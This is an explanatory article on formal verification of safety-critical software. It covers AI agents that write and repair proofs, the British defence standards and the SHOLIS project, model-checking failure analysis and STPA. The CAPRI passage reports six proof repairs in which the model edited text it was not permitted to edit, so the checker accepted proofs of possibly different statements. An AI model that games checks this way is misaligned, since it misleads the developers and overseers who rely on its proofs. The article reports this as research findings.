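In July, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, reported a system that proved every theorem they gave it. The system, Aria, hands a statement to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and lets it write a proof however it likes. Coq, a long-established program for checking proofs, then accepts the attempt or returns the exact error, and the agent can try up to 30 times. Aria also blocks shortcuts such as adding the desired conclusion as an axiom or quietly deleting a theorem.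 It proved:

- all 4,257 statements in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that do several things at once
- 217 statements about Rust's standard libraries
- 318 statements about regular languages, of which earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight.

These are some of the hardest proofs in software verification, and an expert can spend days on one. But human experts had already done a large part of the work by choosing the statements and arranging them so that later ones could build on earlier ones. Most of the original proofs were also public, so the model may have seen them in training. Aria also proved 72 statements that nobody had yet translated from Coq to Lean. Memorization is a less likely explanation for those proofs, although the Coq versions existed.

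Other researchers have used AI for verification from the beginning. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process, with human review, that turns published descriptions of algorithms into checked programs. Its developers have applied it to more than thirty algorithms.

Maintenance matters more for safety-critical systems, which may stay in service for decades. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verifying a modified program is as hard as verifying the original. Donaldson thinks their argument would be much weaker if AI could update proofs as the code changes. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 broken proofs in Isabelle, another proof checker. In 180 runs, its AI workflows produced 138 valid repairs. Isabelle accepted six more, but in those the model had changed text it wasn't permitted to change. Such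 a repair might prove something other than what the developer intended.

All six came from workflows that let the model edit a whole file. When it could change only the body of the proof, it broke no rules and made 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, compared with 31 in 36 for the corresponding whole-file workflow. That is a small loss for safety work, though 12 proofs are a small sample. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a larger maintenance task, in which OpenAI's Codex helped repair the proofs of a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory, after a change made an old invariant false. The final theorem stayed the same. The paper presents this as supervised maintenance, with people directing the agent.

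Generating proofs with AI still costs money. In July, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) called the price of using the models "prohibitively high", and in October *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) still described generating proofs as a central bottleneck. Both papers present ways to cut the cost, so they have some reason to stress it. AI also helps less with methods such as model checking because, as Donaldson points out, a language model cannot reduce the number of states in a system. He expects AI to make formal methods easier to start using but to leave fewer people with deep expertise.

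### The difficulty of specification

A cheap proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much the statement matters. They took 500 real problems from Python projects, each with a known fix, and built a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each one. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to solve the problems under different conditions:

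- With only the ordinary description of the problem, it solved 85.0%.
- With a correct formal specification as well, it solved 95.1%.
- When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, it did no better than without one.

Only 56% of the model's own specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour, so wrong code could also satisfy them. Tests were not a reliable substitute, since about a quarter of the fixes that passed every test still had counterexamples. Other language models did much of the auditing, so the 56% is approximate. The correct specifications also came from a process that had access to the human fix, so the ten-point gain shows how much a good specification helps someone who already has one.

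Other work from 2026 supports this. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the gap between what users want and what a specification expresses "the bottleneck". In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that real software often has no specification and that good ones still take a lot of effort to write. Specifications are also hard to judge. According to *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), systems that generate them commonly rely on indirect signals, such as whether the result compiles or passes tests.

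For ordinary software, then, much of the difficulty has moved from the proof to the specification, although proofs still take effort. Safety-critical systems have the further problem that nobody may have identified the flaw yet. In SWE-Proof, someone had already written down what was wrong, but the A320's designers had no bug report about a light touchdown on a flooded runway. An AI agent could translate their requirement perfectly and still reproduce its weakness.

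Today, AI agents could probably write many of the proofs that the Sizewell B team needed. But Nuclear Electric attributed most of the expense to translating English documents into mathematics, the step where current models are least reliable.

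## Britain's attempt to require both proof and hazard analysis

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to require proof from the start of a project, whereas the regulator at Sizewell B had demanded it after the software was written. In April 1991 the ministry issued two linked interim standards. Def Stan 00-56 required hazard analysis to identify the safety-critical parts of a system, and Def Stan 00-55 required formal methods for the software in those parts. The ministry dropped 00-55 in 2005, but by then the company Praxis had built a naval system under both standards and published the results.

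### How the two standards fitted together

Work on the standards began inside the ministry in the early 1980s, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991). In April 1989 a defence minister told Parliament that no existing standard for safety-related software was adequate for defence equipment. He added that an international committee had since begun writing a civilian standard (Hansard, 1989).

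00-55 required proof for safety-critical software, but projects first needed a way to decide which software was safety-critical. Geary (1991), who worked in the ministry's naval procurement branch, explains in *Safety Management* that work on 00-56 began in early 1989 to meet this need. Geary reports that some projects had left hazard analysis until shortly before the system was due for acceptance. Safety committees had often started work after the early design decisions, and then spent their time writing papers and collecting approvals.

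Under 00-56, analysts start with the whole system in its operational setting and work downwards, examining only the more critical elements in depth. They give each element a safety classification, which determines the design rules that apply to it. For the interlock, they would classify the program that opens the lock as critical, because an error in it could allow reverse thrust in flight. The program would then have to meet 00-55. Software that only logged brake temperatures for mechanics probably would not. Geary presented this as a way to control costs, since contractors would do the extra work only on critical software.

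A classification sets how rigorously programmers must work, but someone still has to decide what they must prove by turning each hazard into a property of the program.

### The 1989 drafts

The early drafts of 00-55 required a formal specification, a formal design, and formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Suppliers said this was unrealistic with the technology of the time. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) recalls a launch event for the interim standard where industry representatives "queued up" to say that the standard could not work, without suggesting an alternative. He thinks companies were taking advice from their star programmers, who had the most to lose from a new method. Amey was not a neutral observer, since he worked for Praxis, whose business depended on formal methods.

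Some people with no stake in British defence contracts also had doubts. *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems* (Williams, 1992), a report for an American government laboratory, concluded that proofs of correctness might not be mature enough to include in standards. Williams thought formal methods were weakest at handling timing and programs that do several things at once, both of which matter in control systems.

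The minister had said that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory. In the end the ministry kept the requirement. Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, lists what the 1991 version of 00-55 called for:

- a formal specification of the system's behaviour
- formal proof about both the specification and the code
- fully independent verification and validation
- analysis of information flow, timing and memory use without running the program
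- formalised safety management and quality systems.

The ministry also revised 00-56 after trying the 1989 draft on live projects. The trials showed that its classification scheme was too simple. Contractors also found it hard to quote a fixed price for a safety assessment, because they had little experience of pricing the work and how much was needed depended on the designer's documents. The 1991 version refined the classification, treated the human operator as part of the system, and let engineers in mature fields rely on established design rules instead of deep analysis.

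Engineers usually make a civilian machine safe by having it stop or hand control to a person. Geary gives the counterexample of a gun system that defends a ship against incoming missiles. If it shuts itself down during an attack, the crew may die. The revised standard therefore also allowed engineers to weigh the hazards of a weapon system against the greater hazard of leaving the ship undefended.

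### SHOLIS

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. Praxis began the project in 1993 and wrote the software as a subcontractor. Chapman, who worked on SHOLIS, calls it the first system built in an attempt to meet all the requirements of the interim 00-55. The main account is *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), by King, Hammond and colleagues. Three of its four authors worked for Praxis.

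SHOLIS holds a database of limits for each type of helicopter and each operation. It continually compares sensor readings with the limits the crew have selected, and gives audible and visual alarms when conditions exceed them. One hazard is therefore that it gives no alarm when conditions exceed the limits, which could lead to the loss of an aircraft. The software safety analysis put any software that could cause such a hazard in the most critical of four classes.

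The developers wrote the specification in Z, the notation that IBM's Hursley laboratory had used, and the code in SPARK. The specification described 14 system-wide operations. Three of these matter for the warning: *In* checks and stores the sensor readings, *Calc* compares them with the limits and updates the alarm state, and *Out* produces the output. The safety property was that performing *In*, *Calc* and *Out* in that order gives the correct warning.

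A much simplified version, with one wind sensor, shows how such a proof works. Let *w* be the sensor's reading and *L* the selected limit. In stores *w* as *s*. Calc sets an alarm flag to true if *s* > *L* and to false otherwise. Out sounds the alarm if the flag is true and silences it if not. The aim is to prove that the alarm ends up sounding exactly when *w* > *L*. We can work backwards from the result:

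1. Out follows the flag, so before Out the flag must be true exactly when *w* > *L*.
2. Calc sets the flag by comparing *s* with *L*, so before Calc, *s* > *L* must hold exactly when *w* > *L*.
3. In makes *s* equal to *w*, so before In, *w* > *L* must hold exactly when *w* > *L*, which is always true.

The proof depends on *L* staying the same throughout. In Z, an operation may change any variable unless the specification says otherwise. If the specification of the operation *In* didn't say that *L* stays the same, *L* could have any value afterwards and the last step of the proof would fail. The developers of SHOLIS made four mistakes of this general kind.

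"Exactly when" also rules out false alarms. The developers proved this too, because an unnecessary alarm could prevent a helicopter from landing safely. Like the interlock, SHOLIS had to control two opposite dangers. The proof does not cover whether the sensor measures the wind correctly, whether the limits in the database are right for the helicopter, or whether anyone hears the alarm.

### From the specification to the code

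The team wrote roughly 150 proofs about the Z documents, filling some 500 pages. The proofs were careful arguments written by hand, with some help from tools. The proof engineers reviewed each other's work, and an independent team within Praxis checked a sample and found only typographical errors. The customer did not review any of the proofs.

For the code, the team translated the Z descriptions of each critical routine into preconditions and postconditions. The SPARK tools then generated about 9,000 proof obligations, or formulas to prove. About 3,100 concerned functional and safety properties, and 5,900 concerned run-time errors. An automatic tool proved 6,800 of the 9,000. Engineers proved the rest with an interactive tool, except for a few that depended on missing hardware descriptions or closely resembled obligations already proved.

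The team proved functional properties only for the critical code. But all the software ran on one processor, so a crash or an endless loop in a less important routine could have stopped the alarms. The team therefore proved the whole program free of run-time errors, explained why every loop would end, and showed that less critical code could not corrupt critical data.

Complete postconditions became too long to manage for the program's top-level routines. One mid-level routine already had a postcondition of 315 lines, and the main scheduler's would have been at least ten times as long. For the top-level routines, the team proved only selected properties, including the safety properties.

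### Faults and effort

The whole project took 19 person-years and uncovered 330 faults. King and colleagues counted only errors that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. The table combines these totals with percentages from a university slide, *Fault Breakdown*, and an assumed 220 working days a year. An earlier paper on the project by King and the same colleagues gives nearly identical percentages.

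| Checking phase | Faults found | Share of total effort | Person-days per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proof | 53 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Unit test | 52 | 25% | 20 |
| Integration test | 4 | 1% | 10 |
| Code proof | 17 | 4.5% | 11 |
| System validation test | 71 | 9.5% | 6 |
| Acceptance test | 4 | 1.5% | 15 |

The developers found most of the other faults while designing and writing the code. The figures for integration and acceptance testing are based on about four faults each, so they mean little.

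Specification proof found about as many faults as unit testing with a tenth of the effort. Part of this advantage came from doing the proof first, when there were more faults to find. The effort figure also leaves out writing the specification, which Praxis says it would have written in Z anyway. Counting the entire specification phase as proof would raise the effort to about 6 person-days per fault, similar to system validation and still far below unit testing.

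The work on the specification allows a better comparison. The developers and the independent team had already reviewed the specification. The proof engineers then worked on its proofs while the independent team wrote about 300 pages of system test cases from the same document, with similar effort. The proof engineers found 50 faults in the specification, while the independent team found four when writing the test cases. King and colleagues think proof found more faults because it required people to understand the specification more deeply.

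The case for code proof is less clear. It came after much of the unit testing, which makes its lower cost per fault more impressive, but most of the faults it found were run-time errors that could occur only in unlikely circumstances. While proving the safety properties, the team found a more serious fault, a path through the program that broke an invariant. A developer then went to the test installation, pressed a few buttons and put the system into a clearly invalid state.

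King and colleagues did not seriously analyse how severe the faults were, so a phase that looks efficient may have found less important ones. They also say that 330 faults from one commercial project are too few to be conclusive. The table is good evidence that proof was worth its cost on SHOLIS, but not a basis for predicting the ratio on another project.

### What proof found and missed

About 70% of the specification proofs concerned the preconditions of operations. King and colleagues sorted faults from these proofs into five main types:

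| Type of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements for one operation | 11 |
| Missing cases, such as an unconsidered combination of inputs | 7 |
| Behaviour that did not match what the users needed | 6 |
| No record of earlier events, such as whether the crew had made a selection | 4 |
| No stated value for part of the system after an operation | 4 |

In the six cases of wrong behaviour, the precondition was as expected. The engineers noticed the mistakes because they had to work out exactly what the specification meant, and it differed from what they understood the system should do. An automatic prover could have finished the same proofs without exposing the mistakes. AI agents can now write proofs, but a project that delegates all of its proof work to them may lose some of the benefit that SHOLIS got from it.

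System validation, which tests the complete system, still found 71 faults. Many came from the requirements or from mistakes in translating them into Z, so proofs about the code could not reveal them.

Unit testing found faults in two small but critical calculations with fractional numbers. SPARK's proof model could not handle rounding precisely, so engineers analysed the accuracy by hand. The team also ran into a bug in the compiler's optimiser, so it switched the optimiser off.

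Amey describes a problem that emerged late and lay outside the formal model. SHOLIS had to keep working while someone removed and replaced arbitrary circuit boards, and Z had no way to express that. Some such faults were found only in acceptance testing. He also reports that nobody had found errors in SHOLIS during sea trials and initial deployment. That is encouraging, but the report comes from the company that built the software, and he does not say how long the system had been in use.

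### The end of the requirement

The ministry revised both standards while Praxis was working on SHOLIS. The 1996 edition of 00-56 was a general standard for safety management, whereas the title of the 1991 edition had covered only computers and programmable electronics. The ministry's new 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), applied to all "safety related" software, a wider category than the "safety critical" software in the old title. It explicitly excluded the safety of the whole system, so contractors still needed 00-56 for that.

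By 2003 the ministry was considering suggestions for larger changes, which McDermid, in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, attributes to industry's experience with the standards and to an internal reform of defence standards. The ministry issued a new interim 00-56 in December 2004 and declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, which removed the explicit requirement for formal methods. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, describe the approach in the 2007 edition of 00-56. Contractors could choose their own methods, but they had to present a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that the system was safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment.

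This was more flexible, but it left contractors with less direction on software. People had expected 00-56 to fill the gap, but Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, writes that such guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts, and that the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry also wanted more clarity and consistency when buying software, so it decided to bring 00-55 back.

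The Ministry of Defence published the new version, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems*, in December 2014 and another edition in April 2016. "Programmable elements" include programmable hardware as well as software. Contractors must achieve, assure and manage the integrity of the design, including during in-service support. They can use formal proof as evidence of this, but the standard no longer requires it.

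### Whether compulsion worked

SHOLIS disproved the claim that nobody could meet the 1991 standard, but it does not show that every supplier could have done so. The engineers who wrote the proofs were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked with formal methods for several years, though only one had used SPARK's proof tools before. The program also ran as a single process on a single processor, and King and colleagues doubted that they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. Their doubt supports Williams's caution about programs that do several things at once.

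Limited computing power was an obstacle then, but it largely no longer is. In a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chapman (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, recalls that in 1996 the prover took whole nights or weekends to finish some of the larger routines. Twenty years later, a computer could recheck the entire proof in a few minutes.

A mandate can also encourage developers to leave the required method until the end. In his earlier paper, Chapman describes another highly critical control system, whose developers chose SPARK to satisfy regulatory requirements. They generated ordinary code from design diagrams and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The generated code broke SPARK's rules, the late changes distorted the design, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. Chapman does not say that 00-55 applied to this project, but any standard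 that requires proof without influencing the early design could produce the same result.

Companies may also resist proof because they fear setting a precedent. Jones and Thomas describe a meeting at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, before it ordered the iFACTS tools. Someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might always demand such strong evidence, but NATS went ahead.

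The SHOLIS figures support a narrower requirement better than they support the whole 1991 standard. The ministry could require contractors to write each software-related hazard as a formal property, prove that the specification satisfies that property, and prove that the code is free of run-time errors. On SHOLIS, all the specification proofs took about half a person-year. Whether a full functional proof of the code is also required could depend on how critical and complex the program is. The ministry would still need system tests, and people who know how helicopters land on ships, to check the requirements themselves.

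## Using model checkers to find dangerous failure combinations

The SHOLIS proofs showed that the alarm sounds whenever the sensor reading exceeds the limit. A safety engineer also has to ask what happens when the sensor fails, alone or together with something else. Engineers traditionally answer this by drawing fault trees by hand. In model-based safety analysis, they write a formal model of the system and the ways its parts can fail, and a model checker finds which combinations of failures are dangerous.

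### From a working model to a fault tree

Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015), in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, describe a tool of this kind from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute. An analysis with xSAP goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers model the system's normal behaviour and check that the hazard cannot occur while everything works.
2. They choose failure modes for each component from a library, such as a valve that sticks closed or a sensor that gives random readings. xSAP adds these to the model automatically.
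3. They write the hazard as a formula about the model's variables.
4. The model checker searches for every minimal combination of failures that allows the hazard.
5. xSAP turns the combinations into a fault tree. If the engineers supply a probability for each failure, it also calculates the probability of the hazard.

The fourth step needs an exact definition of a dangerous combination. In *Formal Safety Analysis of a Radio-Based Railroad Crossing Using Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis*, Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn use a method that generalises both fault trees and failure mode analysis. In this method, a set of failures is critical if the system can reach the hazard when those failures, and no others, may occur. A critical set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is critical.

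Because the failures in a set may occur but don't have to, allowing an extra failure can add behaviours to the model but never remove any. Every set that contains a critical set is therefore also critical, and the model checker can skip it, which saves a lot of work. Once the list of minimal critical sets is complete, preventing one failure from each set prevents the hazard, at least in the model.

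### Two sensors and a comparator

Suppose a function like MCAS pushes an aircraft's nose down when sensor A reads a high angle of attack. To guard against a bad reading, the designers add a second sensor, B, and a comparator, C, that blocks the function when the sensors disagree. The hazard is that the function acts while the real angle is normal. There are three possible failures: A sticks at "high", B sticks at "high", and C always reports agreement.

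The model checker starts with no failures and works upwards:

| Failures allowed | When the real angle is normal | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both sensors read normal | No |
| A | A reads high, and the comparator blocks the function | No |
| B | The function reads normal from A | No |
| C | The function reads normal from A | No |
| A and B | Both sensors read high, so they agree | Yes |
| A and C | A reads high, and the comparator wrongly reports agreement | Yes |
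| B and C | The function reads normal from A | No |

The checker skips the eighth combination, all three failures, because it contains a critical set. The fault tree is "A and (B or C)". Someone drawing it by hand might have assumed the two sensors were interchangeable and added the combination of B and C, which is harmless because the function takes its reading from A.

If each sensor has a 10⁻⁵ chance of sticking at "high" during an hour's flight and the comparator has a 10⁻⁷ chance of failing, the two combinations have probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹². As in a manual fault tree, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. xSAP assumes they are, unless the analyst declares a common cause, such as debris from a burst engine that hits several components.

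The same model can also show the comparator's disadvantage. Suppose the hazard is instead that the function fails to act when the angle really is high. Only a failure of sensor A could cause this without the comparator. Adding the comparator means that either sensor sticking at "normal" can cause it, as can a comparator that always reports disagreement.

### AltaRica, xSAP and AADL

The main families of tools differ in how analysts add failures to the model. In AltaRica, a French modelling language, analysts describe each component by its states, the events that change them (including failures) and the values it passes to connected components. They usually write this model specifically for the safety analysis. With xSAP, engineers can start from a model of the design and add failures to it, which keeps the design and safety models consistent.

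AADL is a language for describing a system's architecture as components and connections. *An architecture-based dependability modeling framework using AADL* (2007) explains that AADL's Error Model Annex lets analysts attach reusable error models to the components, using the architecture as a skeleton. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) reports that the annex's current version also has a library of error models and a way to express how errors spread.

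These error models are separate from any description of what the components do. In *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, a report for the FAA, Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020) object that the analyst therefore has to construct much of the fault tree by hand. An analyst could state that two components back each other up when the design connects them in series, and the original analysis did little to catch such mistakes. A newer analysis that follows the flow of errors does better.

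AGREE, another AADL extension, has the opposite gap, since it describes what components do but not how they fail. A later safety annex adds faults to AGREE's models and calculates minimal combinations of faults and their probabilities.

### The AIR6110 wheel brakes

The best-documented large example is the brake system of an imaginary airliner with eight braked wheels. SAE described it in 2011 in AIR6110, a worked example of how to apply SAE's development and safety guides. A main hydraulic circuit works the brakes under computer control, and a selector valve switches to a back-up circuit if the main one loses pressure. In an emergency, an accumulator supplies the back-up circuit with stored hydraulic pressure.

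In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) modelled the four architectures in SAE's example and added a fifth. The team came from Boeing and the institute that develops xSAP.

| Architecture | Hydraulics | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One circuit | One control unit |
| 2 | Two circuits, accumulator after the selector valve | Two separate control units |
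| 3 | As in 2 | One control unit with two channels |
| 4 | Accumulator before the selector valve, which also responds to the control system's status | As in 3 |
| 2bis (added) | As in 4 | As in 2 |

The fourth architecture has 169 component instances. The team gave it 33 kinds of failure, which produced 261 fault variables. If each fault is either present or absent, there are about 4 × 10⁷⁸ combinations, too many for any tool to try one by one. Newer model-checking algorithms can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, and Bozzano and colleagues report that the older algorithms could not analyze these architectures at all.

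The team found the design flaw through basic checks on the model, before building any fault trees. When the accumulator is placed after the selector valve, an accumulator fault can apply the brakes without a command. SAE's example mentions this problem only for architecture 3, but the checks showed that architecture 2 had it too. SAE's imaginary engineers had therefore compared the costs of two designs with the same flaw. Architecture 2bis shows that they could have corrected it a step earlier. The finding is real but less impressive than discovering an unknown flaw, because SAE's document had already described the problem in a closely related design.

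The team then started 3,150 fault tree calculations, covering different hazards, architectures and limits on the number of failures. All but 61 finished within ten hours. In architecture 4, the model checker found no single failure that could cause the loss of all braking, but it found 6 pairs, 627 triples and 629 sets of four that could. The search for sets of five timed out, so the calculated probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is only a lower bound.

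The analysis found nine failures that could each, on their own, make one wheel brake unexpectedly, and it put the probability of this event at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The requirement is that the event be "extremely improbable" during take-off, which in aviation means about one in a billion per flight hour. But the team had removed the phase of flight from the model, so this figure doesn't show that the design fails the requirement, though someone who saw only the fault tree could easily conclude that it does.

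### Two level crossings

*Formal Safety Analysis in Industrial Practice* (Daskaya, Huhn and Milius, 2011) gives a better sense of how hard the analysis can be on an industrial design. It analyses two controllers for a railway level crossing, using models that Siemens supplied. Both controllers did the same job, but their developers described one as states and transitions and the other as a flow of data. They used SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software with a built-in model checker.

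The hazard was a signal showing the crossing as secure while one of the crossing's two groups of lights and barriers was off. The team identified ten failure modes. Only one, the warning lights switching off when they should be on, was critical by itself. The model checker took an average of 64 seconds per failure mode for the state-based controller and 336 seconds for the other.

The results for pairs of failures were far less complete. The team found two critical pairs, each combining a stuck barrier with a sensor that fails to detect it. Of the 30 pairs it considered, 23 remained unresolved for the state-based controller and 28 for the other controller. Any unresolved pair might cause an accident, so a safety engineer could not rely on this analysis to rule out other dangerous pairs.

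The safety requirement did allow the unsafe state to occur briefly, provided that the controller switched off the signal as quickly as possible. For the state-based controller, the model checker had still not finished trying to prove this after a week. The design depended on 14 timers, and SCADE's model checker had to step through every cycle while they ran. The team eventually translated the difficult component by hand into the language of UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems that can jump straight to the next relevant moment. UPPAAL finished within seconds, but the team had only tested, not proved, that the two versions matched.

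Huhn and Milius (2014), in *Observations on formal safety analysis in practice*, report that they finally classified every relevant failure combination as critical or uncritical by identifying a crucial liveness property specific to the design. So the method worked on an industrial system, but only for people who knew both the design and the model checkers very well. The two controllers did the same job and were about the same size, so a company could not easily have predicted which would be easier to analyse.

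### Failures missing from the model

The main objection to model-based safety analysis is that a model checker can combine only the failures that someone has put into the model. If the analyst forgets that sensor B can stick at "high", the model checker finds just one minimal set in the example above, A with the comparator. The calculated probability falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹², and nothing in the output shows that a failure is missing.

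The structure of a model can also exclude a failure, so adding the missing failure mode is not always enough. A sensor with a weak electrical signal may appear "high" to one receiver and "normal" to another, which engineers call a Byzantine failure. If sensor A does this, the function reads "high" while the comparator reads "normal", which agrees with B, so a single failure causes the hazard. A model that gives A only one output value can't represent this failure. Wilkinson and colleagues describe such a failure on the Space Shuttle during a launch countdown, and warn that the most common fault-tolerance mechanisms are vulnerable to it.

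The brake study has a similar gap. Architecture 3 replaces architecture 2's two separate control units with one two-channel unit, so a single event, such as a fire, could disable both channels. The fault trees for the two architectures are nevertheless identical, which suggests that the change does not affect safety. Bozzano and colleagues recognise that the channels can fail together in very rare situations because they share a box, but leave the analysis of common causes to later work.

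Wilkinson and colleagues reworked the same brake system with the same tools and noticed other simplifications in the earlier model. It treated hydraulic fuses, which are meant to limit leaks, as simple pipes that could only fail closed. It also omitted leaks further downstream and valves that stop fluid from flowing backwards. They thought the brake pedals had surprisingly few back-up sensors. They warn that the volume of results can overwhelm reviewers, who may then miss the most important failures, and they consider the method closer to reliability analysis than to safety analysis. Leveson, who developed STPA, was a co-author, but the omissions they list do not depend on her theory.

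Defenders can reply that manual fault trees have the same weakness, and that a model is much easier to correct. When engineers learn of a new failure mode, they can add it to the model and recalculate every tree. They can also use a more general technique that Bozzano and colleagues applied to the brakes. Each component has a contract specifying what it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. The tool treats any breach of the guarantee as a failure, so analysts do not have to list the ways a valve could break. This method took only a few minutes, but it can include combinations that no real failures would cause.

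Contracts help with unknown failures inside a component, but less with unexpected connections between components. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a cooling fan that acted as an air conditioner, producing condensation that shorted out all of an aircraft's flight control processors. A contract could cover this only if the model included some path for water between the fan and the processors. Reviewers would therefore probably do better to examine the model's components, connections and omissions than to review thousands of combinations that the model checker has already covered.

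### Turning STPA results into formulas

The combinations discussed so far all involve failures, so they would not include the Warsaw landing. STPA covers such cases, and analysts can use its results to write the properties that a model checker checks. Asim Abdulkhaleq and his colleagues proposed rules for translating each unsafe control action into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Analysts first use tables to define the context that makes a command unsafe. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) also derives requirements and tests from such tables.

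For the interlock, "the lock opens in flight" becomes:

G(*in flight* → ¬*open*)

G means "at every moment", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A model checker can then search for a run of the program that breaks the rule.

Timing is harder to translate. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, found mistakes in the earlier rules. For a command that comes too late, the earlier formula would be:

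G((*landed* → *open*) ∧ ¬(*landed* U *open*))

Here ∧ means "and", and U means "until". Suppose the aircraft lands and the lock opens immediately, as it should. The first half of the formula is true. But "landed until open" is also true, so the second half is false, and the formula rejects a perfectly good landing. In fact, no run in which the aircraft ever lands can satisfy it. Petzold and von Hanxleden replace it with:

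(*landed* → *open*) ∧ G(¬*landed* → X(*landed* → *open*))

X means "at the next step", so the lock must open at the first step in which the aircraft has landed. The phrase "the command is not provided" has two meanings, because the controller might have to send the command at every step while the context lasts, or only once. An English list of unsafe actions can leave this ambiguous, but engineers have to choose one meaning to write the formula.

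Petzold and von Hanxleden go further and generate a first version of the controller from the formulas. They had to extend STPA with a list of desired commands, because rules about unsafe commands do not cover everything a useful controller must eventually do. Engineers also have to resolve any conflicting rules before they start. For the interlock, they would have to settle the conflict between braking early and preventing reverse thrust in flight, which is the hardest part of the design.

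The result still depends on how engineers define *landed*. If they use the interlock's own variable, *sensed ground*, the program at Warsaw satisfies both rules. To expose the problem, they would need a separate variable for the actual landing and a model of how the struts and wheels respond to a wet runway. An analyst has to think of the wet runway during STPA's fourth step, finding loss scenarios. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) quotes an earlier description of this step as "the usual 'magic' one", and tries to support the step with automated logical reasoning in a simple case study.

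### Hazards drafted by language models

Language models are an obvious choice for this kind of brainstorming, partly because STPA produces so much paperwork. A small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, by the estimate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In the software the paper describes, engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. OpenAI's GPT-4o then drafts unsafe actions and scenarios in batches of 50, and an engineer rejects the bad ones.

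Early tests of this idea were discouraging. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than half of a language model's STPA outputs were correct, and another in which about half were. A third found the results unreliable without human intervention. If half the outputs were wrong, an engineer reviewing the 400 items above would have to reject about 200. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report "a high degree of accuracy" for GPT-4o on a case study from the STPA handbook, but the handbook is public, so the model may have been trained on it. All of these models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

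This kind of accuracy measures the share of the model's suggestions that an engineer accepts, so a tool could score 100% by listing only obvious hazards. Safety engineers also need to know how many hazards the model misses. A better test would use systems whose accidents or near misses are known to the organisers but absent from the model's training data.

Using a language model also introduces new ways for the analysis to go wrong. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to their own AI tool for hazard analysis. They identified several problems that an ordinary STPA would not raise:

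- The tool might fail to log a call to the language model.
- Its rules might change between runs.
- It might email a report that still contains errors.
- Someone might tamper with the system description to steer the analysis.

They turned each into a safety constraint on the tool. The exercise helps trace how the tool reached a result, but it does not measure how often the hazards the tool lists are correct.

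Formal tools can catch some of a language model's mistakes. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of recent research, describes systems in which a language model drafts a formal model, a solver looks for a counterexample, and the language model uses any counterexample to correct the draft. In one set of experiments, language models repaired many small faults in Event-B models when given carefully designed prompts and feedback from the verifier. Other researchers use language models to check that a safety model still matches the written specification, which would help with simplifications like those in the brake study.

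However, a solver cannot check whether a property expresses the right hazard. In the SWE-Proof experiment, specifications written by a language model often left out part of the required behaviour. Suggesting failure modes is a safer task for a language model, because the engineer can add each plausible suggestion to the system model and rerun the analysis. If the new failure cannot contribute to the hazard in that model, it will not appear in any minimal combination, and the bad suggestion will have wasted little more than computing time.

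## How proofs count in certification and safety arguments

A proof helps to get an aircraft certified only if the regulator accepts it as evidence. Under DO-178B, the aviation software standard until 2011, testing was the only expected way to show that a finished program met its requirements. Airbus wanted to use proofs instead for parts of the A380's software, and had to get the authorities to accept this as an alternative to the standard. DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011, and its formal methods supplement, DO-333, made proof an ordinary option.

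### What DO-333 asks for

Under DO-178C, developers turn high-level software requirements into low-level requirements for individual routines, and then write the code. They test the finished program against both sets of requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised, because code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

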